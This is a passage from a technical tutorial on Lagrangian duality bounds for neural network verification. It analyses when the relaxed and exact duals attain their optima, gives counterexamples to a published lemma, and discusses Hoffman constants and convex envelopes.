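Dvijotham and colleagues object to the backward-network form for a different reason. The original dual is a convex problem with constraints, but writing it as a network makes it non-convex in $\alpha$. In a network with two hidden layers, the lower layer's $\mu$ contains products of one layer's $\alpha$ with the other's. Every choice of $\alpha$ still gives a valid bound, but a search over $\alpha$ is no longer guaranteed to find the best one, as it would be with a concave dual. Their dual avoids both the constraints and the products by also keeping limits on the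 hidden activations, so a mismatch between $\lambda^{(l-1)}$ and $W^{(l)\top}\mu^{(l)}$ leaves the bound finite instead of making it $-\infty$. They start from the exact problem's activation equations, but prove that for ReLU networks the result is equivalent to the dual of Ehlers's linear program.

| Dual | Limits kept on hidden values | Free variables |
|---|---|---|
| Dvijotham and colleagues | pre-activations and activations | $\mu$ for every neuron, and $\lambda$ for every neuron below the last hidden layer |
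| Salman and colleagues | pre-activations | $\mu$ for every neuron |
| Wong and Kolter | none | $\alpha \in [0, 1]$ for every unstable neuron |

Keeping more limits means searching over more multipliers, but those multipliers have fewer conditions to meet. Dvijotham and colleagues' form suits a general-purpose gradient method, which can start from any multipliers, while Wong and Kolter's form requires very few choices to produce a bound.

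## When do the primal and dual values coincide?

The relaxed problem of the running example and its dual have the same optimal value, $-0.5$, because the relaxed problem is a linear program. The relaxed problem of any ReLU network is also a linear program if the input set is polyhedral, meaning that it is defined by finitely many linear inequalities, as a box is. Ajayi, Gupte and colleagues (2020) note in *On strong duality, theorems of the alternative, and projections in conic optimization* that a feasible point is enough for strong duality in polyhedral problems but not in convex problems in general. With valid pre-activation bounds, the relaxed problem always has a feasible point, namely the values that the real network computes.

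The dual built in the previous section differs slightly from the textbook dual of a linear program, because it keeps the limits on the pre-activations (the box) in the domain and gives them no multipliers. Its best value still equals the primal minimum. For any multipliers of the textbook dual, the terms for the box constraints are zero or negative inside the box, so dropping them and minimising over the box alone cannot lower the bound. The best value of our dual therefore lies between the textbook dual's best value and the primal minimum, which are equal.

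Linear programming no longer covers the problem if the input set is round, such as the ball of all inputs within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of a nominal one, or if the activation bounds are curved, as they are for tanh and sigmoid. For these cases we need a condition that makes the primal and dual values equal in a general convex problem.

### The value function

Whether the primal and dual values coincide depends on how the minimum changes when the constraints shift slightly. Following Salman and colleagues, we add a vector $v^{(l)}$ to the right-hand side of each affine equation, subtract $\underline{u}^{(l)}$ from each lower activation bound and add $\overline{u}^{(l)}$ to each upper one. We leave the input set and the pre-activation limits unchanged. We write $w$ for all the shifts together and define the value function $p(w)$ as the minimum of the shifted problem, with $p(w) = +\infty$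 if no point satisfies the shifted constraints. The function $p$ is convex because the relaxed problem is convex, and $p(0)$ is the relaxed minimum $p^*_{\mathcal{C}}$.

Now fix a vector $y$ of multipliers. At any point that satisfies the shifted constraints, the Lagrangian is at most the objective plus $y^\top w$. It is also at least $g(y)$, the minimum of the Lagrangian over the whole domain. Hence

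$$p(w) \;\ge\; g(y) - y^\top w \qquad \text{for every } w.$$

The right-hand side is a plane below the graph of $p$, with slope $-y$ and height $g(y)$ at $w = 0$. *Lecture 5* (2026), from a convex optimisation course at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), shows that it is the highest plane with that slope that stays below the graph. Solving the dual therefore means choosing the slope for which this plane crosses the vertical axis as high as possible.

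In the running example, suppose the first affine equation becomes $z_1 = x_1 + x_2 + 0.1$. The two triangles now give $y_1 + y_2 \le x_1 + 2.05$, and the minimum drops from $-0.5$ to $-0.55$. The drop is the shift times 0.5, which is the best multiplier we found for that equation.

The TTIC notes give three example problems with one constraint each. The shift $u$ loosens that constraint from "$\le 0$" to "$\le u$".

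| Problem | $p(0)$ | $p(u)$ for $u > 0$ | Duality gap | Does a finite multiplier reach the best dual value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimise $x^2$ subject to $x^2 \le 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes, any $\lambda \ge 0$ |
| minimise $x$ subject to $x^2 \le 0$ | 0 | $-\sqrt{u}$ | 0 | no, $g(\lambda) = -1/(4\lambda)$ |
| minimise $e^{-x}$ subject to $x^2/y \le 0$, with $y > 0$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes, any $\lambda \ge 0$ |

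The graph of $-\sqrt{u}$ is vertical at the origin. Any line through the origin with finite slope lies above the graph for small $u > 0$, so every line below the graph meets the vertical axis below zero, though steeper lines can meet it arbitrarily close to zero. In the problem with $e^{-x}$, the value function jumps from 1 to 0 when $u$ becomes positive. A line that stays below the graph for all $u > 0$ cannot be higher than 0 at $u = 0$, so no multiplier can close the gap of 1.

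The general rule follows from a theorem in TTIC's *Lecture 4* (2026). For a convex $p$ that is finite somewhere and never $-\infty$, the best dual value is the smaller of $p(0)$ and the lowest limiting value of $p$ as the shift approaches zero. The duality gap is therefore zero exactly when $p$ is lower semicontinuous at zero, meaning that it does not jump downward as the shift leaves zero. Dual attainment also requires a plane of finite slope that touches the graph of $p$ at zero.

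### Networks without a strictly feasible point

Slater's condition guarantees that the primal and dual values coincide and that the dual optimum is attained. In a network problem, a strictly feasible point has room on every side, so the problem stays feasible after any small enough shift in the constraints. The value function is then finite all around zero, and a convex function always has a plane of finite slope touching its graph from below at such a point.

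Salman and colleagues give two small ReLU networks that have no such point. In one, the first layer has weight 0 and bias $-1$, so the pre-activation is $-1$ for every input. The verifier uses the loose pre-activation limits $[-1, 1]$. At $-1$, the lower end of this interval, the lower and upper sides of the triangle meet at 0, so no output lies strictly between them.

Their other network takes an input $x \in [-1, 1]$, feeds it unchanged into a ReLU with output $y$, and gives the next neuron the pre-activation $y - 1$ with limits $[0, 1]$. The limits require $y \ge 1$, while the triangle allows at most $y = (x + 1)/2 \le 1$. The only feasible point is $x = y = 1$, again a corner of the triangle. Limits like these can occur when branch and bound assumes an unstable neuron is on.

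With a box of inputs, the relaxed verification problems for both networks are linear programs, so their primal and dual values agree. This argument does not cover curved bounds. If we replace the ReLU with tanh in the network with the constant pre-activation, both envelopes equal $\tanh(-1) \approx -0.76$ at the only possible point, and the lower envelope is curved there. Slater's condition fails, and linear programming duality does not apply.

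### Theorem 4.1 and its proof

Salman and colleagues intended their Theorem 4.1 to cover such cases. They assume that the bounds $\underline{\sigma}^{(l)}$ and $\overline{\sigma}^{(l)}$ have finite Lipschitz constants between the pre-activation limits. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving its argument by a distance $d$ never changes its value by more than $Kd$. For example, the sides of the ReLU triangle have slopes between 0 and 1, so $K = 1$ works. They conclude that $p^*_{\mathcal{C}} = d^*_{\mathcal{C}}$, and in the proof they also claim that the dual optimum is attained.

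The proof rests on their Lemma E.1, which states that the minimum falls at most linearly as the constraints shift:

$$p(w) \;\ge\; p^*_{\mathcal{C}} - C\,\|w\| \qquad \text{for some constant } C \text{ and every } w.$$

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of pairs $(w, t)$ for which some point satisfies the constraints shifted by $w$ and has an objective of at most $t$. This is the region on and above the graph of $p$, and it is convex. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of pairs with $t < p^*_{\mathcal{C}} - C\|w\|$, which is the region below the surface of a downward-opening cone with its tip at $(0, p^*_{\mathcal{C}})$. $\mathcal{B}$ is also convex, and by the lemma it does not intersect $\mathcal{A}$.

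Two disjoint convex sets always have a hyperplane between them. So there are a vector $y$ and numbers $\nu$ and $\alpha$, with $y$ and $\nu$ not both zero, such that

$$y^\top w + \nu t \ge \alpha \;\text{ on } \mathcal{A}, \qquad y^\top w + \nu t \le \alpha \;\text{ on } \mathcal{B}.$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains points with arbitrarily large $t$ and arbitrarily large shifts of the activation bounds. If $\nu$ or any entry of $y$ corresponding to an inequality constraint were negative, the left-hand side would decrease without bound on $\mathcal{A}$, so these must all be nonnegative. The point $(0, p^*_{\mathcal{C}})$ is in $\mathcal{A}$ and on the edge of $\mathcal{B}$, so $\alpha = \nu p^*_{\mathcal{C}}$.

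We must still exclude a vertical hyperplane ($\nu = 0$), which corresponds to no finite multipliers. For any shift $w$, let $t$ rise toward the surface of the cone. The inequality on $\mathcal{B}$ becomes $y^\top w \le \nu C \|w\|$. Since this holds for every $w$, the length of $y$ is at most $\nu C$. If $\nu$ were zero, $y$ would also be zero, which we have excluded, so we can divide by $\nu$. The inequality on $\mathcal{A}$ then shows that the Lagrangian with multipliers $y/\nu$ is never below $p^*_{\mathcal{C}}$ on the domain, so the dual value at these multipliers reaches the primal minimum.

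The textbook proof under Slater's condition has the same structure, but its $\mathcal{B}$ is only the vertical ray below the tip. A vertical hyperplane can have the whole ray on one side, so that proof uses the strictly feasible point to rule out a vertical separating hyperplane. Here the width of the cone rules it out. The same inequality also shows that some optimal multiplier vector has length at most $C$.

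Salman and colleagues prove the lemma by induction on the layers, starting from the input set, which does not shift. Suppose that in some layer, every activation vector allowed by the shifted constraints lies within a distance $s$ of one allowed by the original constraints. The affine map increases this distance to at most $\|W\|s + \|v\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen a vector. The activation bounds then multiply it by at most a constant that depends on $K$, and their own shifts add a little more. The objective changes by at most the length of $c$ times the distance after the last layer. Since each layer multiplies the distance by about $\|W\|$ times that constant, $C$ can grow exponentially with depth.

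### A missing case in the induction

The affine step of this induction has a gap. Let $\tilde{x}$ be an activation vector that the shifted constraints allow and $x$ the nearest one that the original constraints allow. Salman and colleagues compare the shifted pre-activation $W\tilde{x} + b + v$ with $Wx + b$, but they do not show that $Wx + b$ lies in the box $[\underline{z}, \overline{z}]$, as every allowed pre-activation must. If it lies outside, the nearest allowed pre-activation may be much further away.

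The step is sound if the box contains every pre-activation that the earlier relaxed layers can produce. Boxes from the layer-by-layer recursion satisfy this condition by construction, and boxes from interval arithmetic also satisfy it for ReLU networks. The lemma therefore holds for both kinds of box, so the whole theorem holds too, including dual attainment.

Other boxes cut off values that the relaxed layers can reach. Case splits do this by design, as does Ehlers's tightening step, which uses the specification to exclude inputs that cannot be counterexamples. Even exact pre-activation bounds can do this. The second-layer neuron we added to the running example never has a true pre-activation above $-0.5$, but the relaxed first layer allows values up to $0.5$. A verifier that added the exact upper bound to the relaxed problem would cut off the values between $-0.5$ and $0.5$.

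Salman and colleagues state the theorem for any pre-specified bounds, loose or tight, so boxes of this kind are within its scope.

### A counterexample to the lemma

The following example is new here and can be checked by hand. The input set is the unit disc, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1$. The first layer copies the input, so the pre-activations are $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$, and each enters a ReLU. Their limits are $z_1 \in [1, 2]$ and $z_2 \in [-2, 2]$. The objective is $-y_2$, where $y_2$ is the relaxed output of the second ReLU.

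The disc gives $x_1 \le 1$ and the box gives $z_1 \ge 1$, so the only feasible input is $(1, 0)$. At this input $z_2 = 0$, and the upper side of the triangle limits $y_2$ to at most $(0 + 2)/2 = 1$, so the relaxed minimum is $-1$.

For the dual, the objective fixes $\lambda_2 = 1$ and $\lambda_1 = 0$. Let $\mu$ and $\mu_2$ be the multipliers on the two affine equations, with $\mu \ge 0$. The dual function has three parts:

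- the input term, the minimum of $-\mu x_1 - \mu_2 x_2$ over the disc, which is $-\sqrt{\mu^2 + \mu_2^2}$
- the first neuron, the minimum of $\mu z_1$ over $[1, 2]$, which is $\mu$
- the second neuron, the minimum of $\mu_2 z_2 - (z_2 + 2)/2$ over $[-2, 2]$, which is $-1 - 2\,|\mu_2 - \tfrac12|$

The best choice for $\mu_2$ is $\tfrac12$ whatever $\mu$ is. Moving away from it by $\delta$ costs $2\delta$ in the second neuron's term and can gain at most $\delta$ in the input term. (A negative $\mu$ only makes the bound worse.) This leaves

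$$g(\mu) = -1 + \mu - \sqrt{\mu^2 + \tfrac14}.$$

| $\mu$ | Lower bound $g(\mu)$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | $-1.5$ |
| 1 | $-1.118$ |
| 10 | $-1.0125$ |
| 100 | $-1.00125$ |

The square root is always larger than $\mu$, so $g(\mu)$ is below $-1$ for every finite $\mu$. The shortfall is about $1/(8\mu)$ for large $\mu$, so it tends to zero as $\mu$ grows. The duality gap is therefore zero, but no finite multipliers attain the optimum.

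The lemma fails for the same reason. Shift the first affine equation to $z_1 = x_1 + v$ with a small positive $v$. The box now requires only $x_1 \ge 1 - v$, which opens a thin slice of the disc where $x_2$ can be as large as $\sqrt{2v - v^2}$. The minimum drops to

$$p(v) = -1 - \tfrac12\sqrt{2v - v^2}.$$

The optimal value drops by 0.0705 when $v = 0.01$, about 7 times the shift, and by 0.00707 when $v = 0.0001$, about 71 times the shift. This ratio grows without limit as $v$ shrinks, so no constant $C$ can satisfy Lemma E.1, even though both ReLU relaxations have Lipschitz constant 1. For small $v$, the drop is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{v}$, as it is for the problem of minimising $x$ subject to $x^2 \le 0$ when the constraint is relaxed to $x^2 \le v$.

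The example relies on the coincidence that the box touches the disc at exactly one point. If the lower limit on $z_1$ is 0.99 instead of 1, an input such as $(0.995, 0)$ is strictly feasible, Slater's condition holds, and the finite multiplier $\mu \approx 3.5$ attains the optimum. But the best multiplier grows without bound as the lower limit approaches 1, so a gradient method that starts at zero must move further to reach it.

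A verifier can still prove robustness when no multipliers attain the dual optimum. For example, adding the constant 1.01 to the objective makes the relaxed minimum 0.01. Any $\mu$ above 12.5 then gives a positive bound, which proves robustness. In general, if the duality gap is zero and the relaxed minimum is positive, some finite multipliers have a positive dual value, even if none is optimal.

Non-attainment does matter for a solver that looks for an exact optimum. Many solvers search for a solution of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a system of equations and inequalities that the primal values and multipliers satisfy at an optimum. As the TTIC notes explain, these conditions have a solution only if the gap is zero and both problems attain their optimal values. The disc problem has no such solution, so the solver's multipliers would keep growing.

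### Compactness closes the gap

The primal and dual values are still equal in the disc example. Even without Lemma E.1, they are equal whenever the input set is convex, closed and bounded, the activation bounds are continuous, and the relaxed problem is feasible.

By the rule for value functions, it is enough to show that $p$ does not jump downward next to zero. For any sequence of shifts that tends to zero and keeps the problem feasible, we can pick a point that attains each shifted minimum. These points all lie in one bounded region, because the inputs are in the input set, the pre-activations are in their boxes, and the activation constraints keep each hidden activation within a small distance of the interval from $\underline{\sigma}(z)$ to $\overline{\sigma}(z)$. Some subsequence of the points therefore converges. Since the constraints are continuous and the shifts vanish, the limit point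 satisfies the original constraints, so its objective value is at least $p(0)$. That value is also the limit of the shifted minima along the subsequence. So no sequence of shifted minima can converge to a value below $p(0)$.

The problem with $e^{-x}$ and $x^2/y$ has a gap because its variables are unbounded. For any positive $u$, we can keep $x^2/y$ below $u$ as $x$ grows by choosing $y$ large enough, so the points that lower the objective go to infinity and have no limit.

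A convex program with a bounded, non-empty feasible set has no duality gap, an old result that Ajayi and colleagues cite as the Clark–Duffin theorem. The proof is shorter if the domain bounds the hidden activations, as it does in Dvijotham and colleagues' dual. The whole domain is then compact, and Sion's minimax theorem lets us swap the minimum over the neuron values with the maximum over the multipliers. *Convex programming in optimal control and information theory* (2017) uses this argument to show that its finite-dimensional programs have no duality gap.

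The compactness argument does not use Lipschitz constants, so Theorem 4.1 assumes more than the equality requires. Continuity is a mild condition, since Salman and colleagues prove that the optimal layer-wise bounds of any bounded activation are continuous on the interval between its pre-activation limits.

The Lipschitz condition matters for attainment, even when the box excludes nothing. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is always 0, its limits are $[0, 1]$, its upper bound is $\sqrt{z}$, and the objective is minus its output. The minimum is 0. The dual function is the minimum of $\mu z - \sqrt{z}$ over $[0, 1]$, which equals $-1/(4\mu)$ for $\mu \ge \tfrac12$. This approaches 0 as $\mu \to \infty$, but no finite $\mu$ attains it because $\sqrt{z}$ is infinitely steep at 0.

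### Polyhedral problems keep their multipliers

For a ReLU network with a polyhedral input set, finite multipliers always attain the dual optimum, whatever the box cuts off. The reason is an inequality that Hoffman proved in 1952, which *Complexity of Error Bounds for Systems of Linear Inequalities* (2025) takes as its starting point. For a non-empty polyhedron $P = \{x : Ax \le b\}$ there is a constant $H$ with

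$$\mathrm{dist}(x, P) \;\le\; H\,\big\|(Ax - b)_+\big\| \qquad \text{for every } x,$$

where $(Ax - b)_+$ lists the amounts by which $x$ violates the inequalities. A point that nearly satisfies the constraints is therefore near a point that fully satisfies them. *An algorithm to compute the Hoffman constant of a system of linear constraints* (2018) extends the bound to systems that mix equations and inequalities, which is the form of a network's linear program.

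This repairs the lemma for the linear case. A point that attains the minimum of the problem shifted by $w$ violates the original constraints by at most a fixed multiple of $\|w\|$. By Hoffman's bound, a feasible point lies within some constant times $\|w\|$ of it, and moving there changes the objective by at most that distance times the length of $c$. So the minimum falls at most linearly in $\|w\|$. The polyhedron's inequalities include the box limits, so the argument holds even if those limits exclude reachable values. The separating hyperplane then gives finite multipliers. For example, when Salman and colleagues' network has the limits $[0, 1]$ on its second neuron, the box excludes every reachable value except 0, but the dual still attains the optimum.

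The disc has no such constant. A boundary point with $x_1 = 1 - v$ violates $x_1 \ge 1$ by $v$ but is $\sqrt{2v}$ away from $(1, 0)$, the only feasible input. For $v = 0.0001$, the distance is about 141 times the violation.

The constant can grow without limit if we replace the disc with a regular polygon that has $n$ corners on the unit circle, one of them at $(1, 0)$, and increase $n$. The relaxed minimum is still $-1$ and the dual now attains it, but the smallest multiplier that does so is $\tfrac12\cot(\pi/n)$, which is about 1.2 for an octagon and about 159 for a polygon with 1,000 sides. Dual attainment for linear programs therefore doesn't usefully limit the size of the multipliers. *Explicit Bounds on Hoffman Constants for Sparse Polyhedral Regularizers* (2026) reports that the Hoffman constant also governs how fast first-order methods converge on polyhedral problems, so a large constant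 can slow a verifier that relies on gradient steps. Finding the constant in advance is seldom practical, because its exact value is usually hard to calculate (*Radial-type error bounds for semidefinite feasibility problems without strict feasibility*, 2026). Hoffman's bound does not extend to semidefinite programs, which some of the tighter formulations use.

### Infeasible problems

So far we have assumed that the relaxed problem has a feasible point. After a case split, it may have none if no input produces the assumed activation pattern. The minimum over an empty set is $+\infty$ by convention. For the problems considered here, the dual objective is then unbounded above, so the primal and dual values still coincide.

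To see this, raise the lower limit on $z_1$ in the disc example from 1 to 1.1. No input in the disc reaches that value. The first neuron's term becomes $1.1\mu$, and the dual function is

$$g(\mu) = -1 + 1.1\mu - \sqrt{\mu^2 + \tfrac14}.$$

It equals $-1.018$ at $\mu = 1$, $-0.0125$ at $\mu = 10$ and about 9 at $\mu = 100$. For large $\mu$, increasing $\mu$ by 1 adds about 0.1, which is the distance between the disc and the box.

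A dual verifier needs no separate test for infeasibility. The bound turns positive just before $\mu = 10.2$, and the verifier marks the case as verified. This is correct if the pre-activation bounds are valid, because a case with no inputs contains no counterexample. If a programming error makes the bounds too narrow, the relaxed problem can become infeasible even though real inputs exist. The dual value then grows in the same way, and the verifier accepts a property that may be false.

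Boundedness again matters when the primal problem is infeasible. Ajayi and colleagues consider problems whose constraints leave no direction in which a feasible set could extend to infinity. Under one further technical condition, they prove that if such a problem is infeasible and its dual has a feasible point, then the dual is unbounded. They also show that if arbitrarily small shifts of the constraints are enough to admit a solution to such a problem, then the original constraints admit one too.

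Without boundedness, the dual value can be finite even when the primal is infeasible. Ajayi and colleagues give a family of examples, the smallest of which has the constraints $x_1 + x_3 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 \ge \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$. Together these require $x_3 \ge \sqrt{x_3^2 + 1}$, which is impossible, but the violation shrinks toward zero as $x_3$ grows. The objective is constant at 0 and the best dual value is also 0, but because the primal is infeasible, the duality gap is infinite. This cannot happen in a verifier with a bounded input set and finite pre-activation limits.

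## Does dualising the exact problem give a better bound?

By strong duality, the best bound from the relaxed problem's dual equals the relaxed minimum, which is $-0.5$ in the running example, although the true minimum is 0.5. An obvious alternative is to form the Lagrangian of the exact problem, with its activation equations intact. By weak duality, every choice of multipliers still gives a valid lower bound on the margin.

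### A dual that keeps the true activation

Dvijotham and colleagues built their verifier on this dual. They maximise the violation of a specification and therefore compute upper bounds, but with the signs flipped their Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{O}} = c^\top x^{(L)} + c_0 + \sum_{l} \mu^{(l)\top}\big(z^{(l)} - W^{(l)}x^{(l)} - b^{(l)}\big) + \sum_{l} \lambda^{(l)\top}\big(x^{(l+1)} - \sigma^{(l)}(z^{(l)})\big).$$

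Each activation equation has one multiplier, of either sign, where the relaxed problem had a pair of nonnegative ones. The inputs and hidden activations enter exactly as they did in the relaxed problem's Lagrangian, so the same equations determine $\lambda$ from $\mu$ if the activations have no limits of their own. Only the pre-activation terms differ. If the activation acts on each entry separately, each neuron contributes

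$$h_{\mathcal{O}}(\mu, \lambda) = \min_{\underline{z} \le z \le \overline{z}} \big\{ \mu z - \lambda\,\sigma(z) \big\}.$$

This minimisation may be non-convex, but it is easy to solve because it has a single variable on a bounded interval. The Lagrangian replaces the original non-convex problem, which has thousands of variables, with thousands of these one-variable problems.

The input set doesn't have to be convex either. Dvijotham and colleagues only require an efficient way to optimise a linear function over it. For example, the set of images an attacker can produce by changing at most $k$ pixels is not convex, but to optimise a linear function over it we only have to find the $k$ pixels with the largest effect.

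### Why it looks tighter

The relaxed problem's dual can't exceed the relaxed minimum, while weak duality limits the exact problem's dual only by the exact minimum, which is usually higher. The new dual function is also at least as high at every choice of multipliers. Since $\sigma$ lies between $\underline{\sigma}$ and $\overline{\sigma}$,

$$\mu z - \lambda\,\sigma(z) \;\ge\; \mu z - \lambda^+\,\overline{\sigma}(z) + \lambda^-\,\underline{\sigma}(z) \qquad \text{for every } z \in [\underline{z}, \overline{z}].$$

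Salman and colleagues remark that the exact problem's dual "would seem to be strictly better". The best multipliers for the running example, $\mu = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, show why it isn't:

| $z$ | $-2$ | $-1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ReLU: $0.5z - \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ | $-1$ | $-0.5$ | 0 | $-0.5$ | $-1$ |
| Upper side of the triangle: $0.5z - (0.5z + 1)$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |

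Keeping the true ReLU raises the expression everywhere inside the interval, by as much as 1 at $z = 0$. But the dual function depends only on the minimum, which is $-1$ in both rows.

The same happens at all other multipliers. The earlier formula for an unstable ReLU, $\min\{\mu\underline{z},\, 0,\, (\mu - \lambda)\overline{z}\}$, is the minimum of the values of $\mu z - \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ at $\underline{z}$, 0 and $\overline{z}$. So the dual function $g(m)$ we tabulated for the running example is also the dual function of the exact problem. Its best value is $-0.5$, so the exact problem has a duality gap of 1, equal to the relaxation gap.

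### The equivalence theorem

Salman and colleagues prove that this holds for all non-interactive layers, in which no two outputs depend on the same input entry. These include entry-wise activations, max pooling over disjoint windows (which outputs the largest entry of each window), and any layer with a single output.

Their Theorem 4.2 states that if all activation layers are non-interactive, then

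$$d^*_{\mathcal{O}} = d^*_{\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{opt}}},$$

where $d^*_{\mathcal{O}}$ is the best value of the exact problem's dual and $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the optimal layer-wise relaxation. Corollary 4.3 combines this with strong duality for the relaxed problem to give $d^*_{\mathcal{O}} = p^*_{\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{opt}}}$. It lists ReLU, step, ELU, sigmoid, tanh, polynomials and max pooling with disjoint windows as examples. GELU is not on the list, but it is continuous and entry-wise, so the same result applies.

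The corollary relies on Theorem 4.1. For pre-activation limits that the theorem's proof doesn't cover, the compactness argument gives the same equality if the input set is convex and compact and the relaxed problem is feasible. But keeping the true activation doesn't help with dual attainment. In the disc example, the exact problem has the same dual function as the relaxed one, so no finite multipliers reach the dual's best value of $-1$.

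Dvijotham and colleagues had already proved the ReLU case by direct calculation. They took the dual of Ehlers's linear program and merged each neuron's two multipliers into one, which left the same comparison of three values as for the true ReLU. Their calculation relies on the ReLU being piecewise linear, so Salman and colleagues needed a more general tool, the convex conjugate, to handle curved activations.

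### Proof by conjugates

The conjugate of a function $f$ on an interval $[\underline{z}, \overline{z}]$ is

$$f^*(s) = \max_{\underline{z} \le z \le \overline{z}} \{ s z - f(z) \},$$

with a supremum in place of the maximum if $f$ has jumps. The definition implies that $sz - f^*(s) \le f(z)$ for every $z$. As the TTIC notes explain, $sz - f^*(s)$ is the highest line of slope $s$ that stays below $f$. The conjugate therefore records the height of that line for each slope.

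The biconjugate $f^{**}(z)$ is the height of the highest of these lines at $z$. By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, a function equals its biconjugate if and only if it is convex and lower semicontinuous (leaving aside functions that are infinite everywhere or take the value $-\infty$). So $f^{**}$ is the greatest lower semicontinuous convex function below $f$, called the closed convex envelope of $f$.

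The proof needs one more fact, that $f$ and its envelope have the same conjugate. A line below $f$ is a continuous convex function below $f$, so it can't rise above the greatest such function, the envelope. Any line below the envelope is also below $f$. The same lines therefore lie below both functions, so the highest line of each slope is the same for both.

Now take a neuron with a negative $\lambda$ and write $\lambda = -k$. Its contribution to the dual function is

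$$\min_z \{ \mu z + k\,\sigma(z) \} \;=\; -k \max_z \Big\{ -\frac{\mu}{k}\, z - \sigma(z) \Big\} \;=\; -k\,\sigma^*\!\Big(-\frac{\mu}{k}\Big).$$

The right-hand side depends on $\sigma$ only through its conjugate, so replacing $\sigma$ with its convex envelope $\underline{\sigma}$ changes nothing. For a positive $\lambda$, the same argument applies to $-\sigma$, whose convex envelope is $-\overline{\sigma}$. At $\lambda = 0$ the activation drops out. Hence, for the optimal bounds,

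$$\min_z \big\{ \mu z - \lambda\,\sigma(z) \big\} = \min_z \big\{ \mu z - \lambda^+\,\overline{\sigma}(z) + \lambda^-\,\underline{\sigma}(z) \big\} \qquad \text{for all } \mu \text{ and } \lambda.$$

All the other terms of the two Lagrangians are the same, so the two dual functions are equal for every choice of multipliers. This is stronger than the theorem. For max pooling with disjoint windows, the argument is the same except that $z$ and $\mu$ are vectors with one entry per window entry.

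In the running example, the highest line of slope $-\tfrac12$ that lies below $-\mathrm{ReLU}$ on $[-2, 2]$ is $-\tfrac12 z - 1$. It touches the graph at both ends, and its negation, $\tfrac12 z + 1$, is the upper side of the triangle.

The theorem rules out a better bound, but it is still useful for designing verifiers. The envelopes of a curved activation may have no simple formula, and a solver for the relaxed primal needs them as constraints. Salman and colleagues therefore recommend solving the exact problem's dual for such activations. A verifier that puts the true activation into the Lagrangian gets the optimal layer-wise bound without computing an envelope. If it uses looser bounds, such as a single line on each side, it may have a lower optimum. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) make the same comparison in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian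 Decomposition* and conclude that Dvijotham and colleagues' dual converges to tighter bounds than methods that pass a pair of lines through the network.

### Multipliers cannot exclude mixtures

At the relaxed optimum of the running example, each neuron has pre-activation 1 and output 1.5. No ReLU produces this pair, but it is a weighted average of two pairs that a ReLU does produce:

$$(1,\; 1.5) = \tfrac14\,(-2,\; 0) + \tfrac34\,(2,\; 2).$$

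A neuron with pre-activation $z$ and output $y$ contributes the term $\mu z - \lambda y$ to the Lagrangian. This term is linear, so its value at a mixture of allowed pairs $(z, y)$ is the weighted average of its values at those pairs, and at least one of them gives a value no greater than the mixture does. Including the mixtures among the allowed pairs therefore doesn't change the minimum.

This principle is older than neural network verification. For any problem with a linear objective, affine constraints and a set $X$ of allowed points, moving the affine constraints into the objective gives the same best bound as replacing $X$ with its convex hull, provided strong duality holds for the convexified problem. Frangioni (2004), in *About Lagrangian Methods in Integer Optimization*, calls the version for integer linear programs well known, and *Generalized Linear Programming Solves the Dual*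 relies on an equivalence between convexifying a general problem and dualising it. We saw a small case earlier, where $x$ had to be 0 or 1, and the relaxation to $[0, 1]$ and the exact problem's dual both gave $-0.5$.

In a verification problem, $X$ consists of the input set and the graph of each activation layer, and the affine constraints are the equations $z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}x^{(l)} + b^{(l)}$. The dual therefore also replaces a non-convex input set with its convex hull. If an attacker may change either of two pixels by up to 1, but not both, the allowed changes form a cross, and the dual gives the bound for the diamond $|x_1| + |x_2| \le 1$.

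Changing the form of the dual does not remove this limit. De Palma and colleagues use Lagrangian decomposition, which in general gives duals at least as strong as the ordinary Lagrangian dual. They note that the two optimal values are the same for the network bounding problem. Their dual's advantage is that it gives better bounds before the solver converges.

The size of the exact problem's duality gap is also limited by how far its functions are from convex. *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017) restates a known bound for problems with affine constraints whose objective is a sum of functions of separate variables. The gap is at most the sum of the functions' departures from convexity, counting only the functions for which the optimum needs a mixture. In the running example these functions are $-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ and $-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. Each rises at most 1 above its convex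 envelope, so the gap is at most 2. The actual gap is 1. The bound is strongest when few constraints link many functions, because then only a few of the functions can need mixtures. A network has an affine equation for every neuron, so the bound can't rule out that every function needs a mixture.

### When outputs share inputs

The dual of the exact problem replaces the graph of a whole activation layer with its convex hull, whereas the layer-wise relaxation bounds each output separately. The results are the same if the layer is non-interactive, meaning that no two outputs depend on the same input entry. If two outputs do share an entry, the convex hull can be smaller than the layer-wise relaxation, and the dual can give a better bound.

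Consider a layer that sorts two numbers. It outputs

$$y_1 = \max(z_1, z_2), \qquad y_2 = \min(z_1, z_2),$$

where $z_1 = x$, $z_2 = -x$ and $x$ ranges over $[-1, 1]$. The objective is to minimise $y_1 + y_2$. The larger and the smaller of two numbers add up to the sum of the numbers, so $y_1 + y_2 = z_1 + z_2 = 0$ for every input, and the exact minimum is 0.

To relax the outputs separately, we need a lower bound for each. The maximum is convex, so it is its own convex envelope. The minimum is concave, and its convex envelope on the square $[-1, 1]^2$ is $\max(-1,\, z_1 + z_2 - 1)$, which equals the minimum at the four corners. Since $z_1 + z_2 = 0$, the relaxed problem requires only $y_1 \ge |x|$ and $y_2 \ge -1$. Its optimal value is $-1$, at $x = 0$.

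The exact problem's dual does better. The objective sets both entries of $\lambda$ to $-1$, so with multipliers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ on the affine equations the layer contributes

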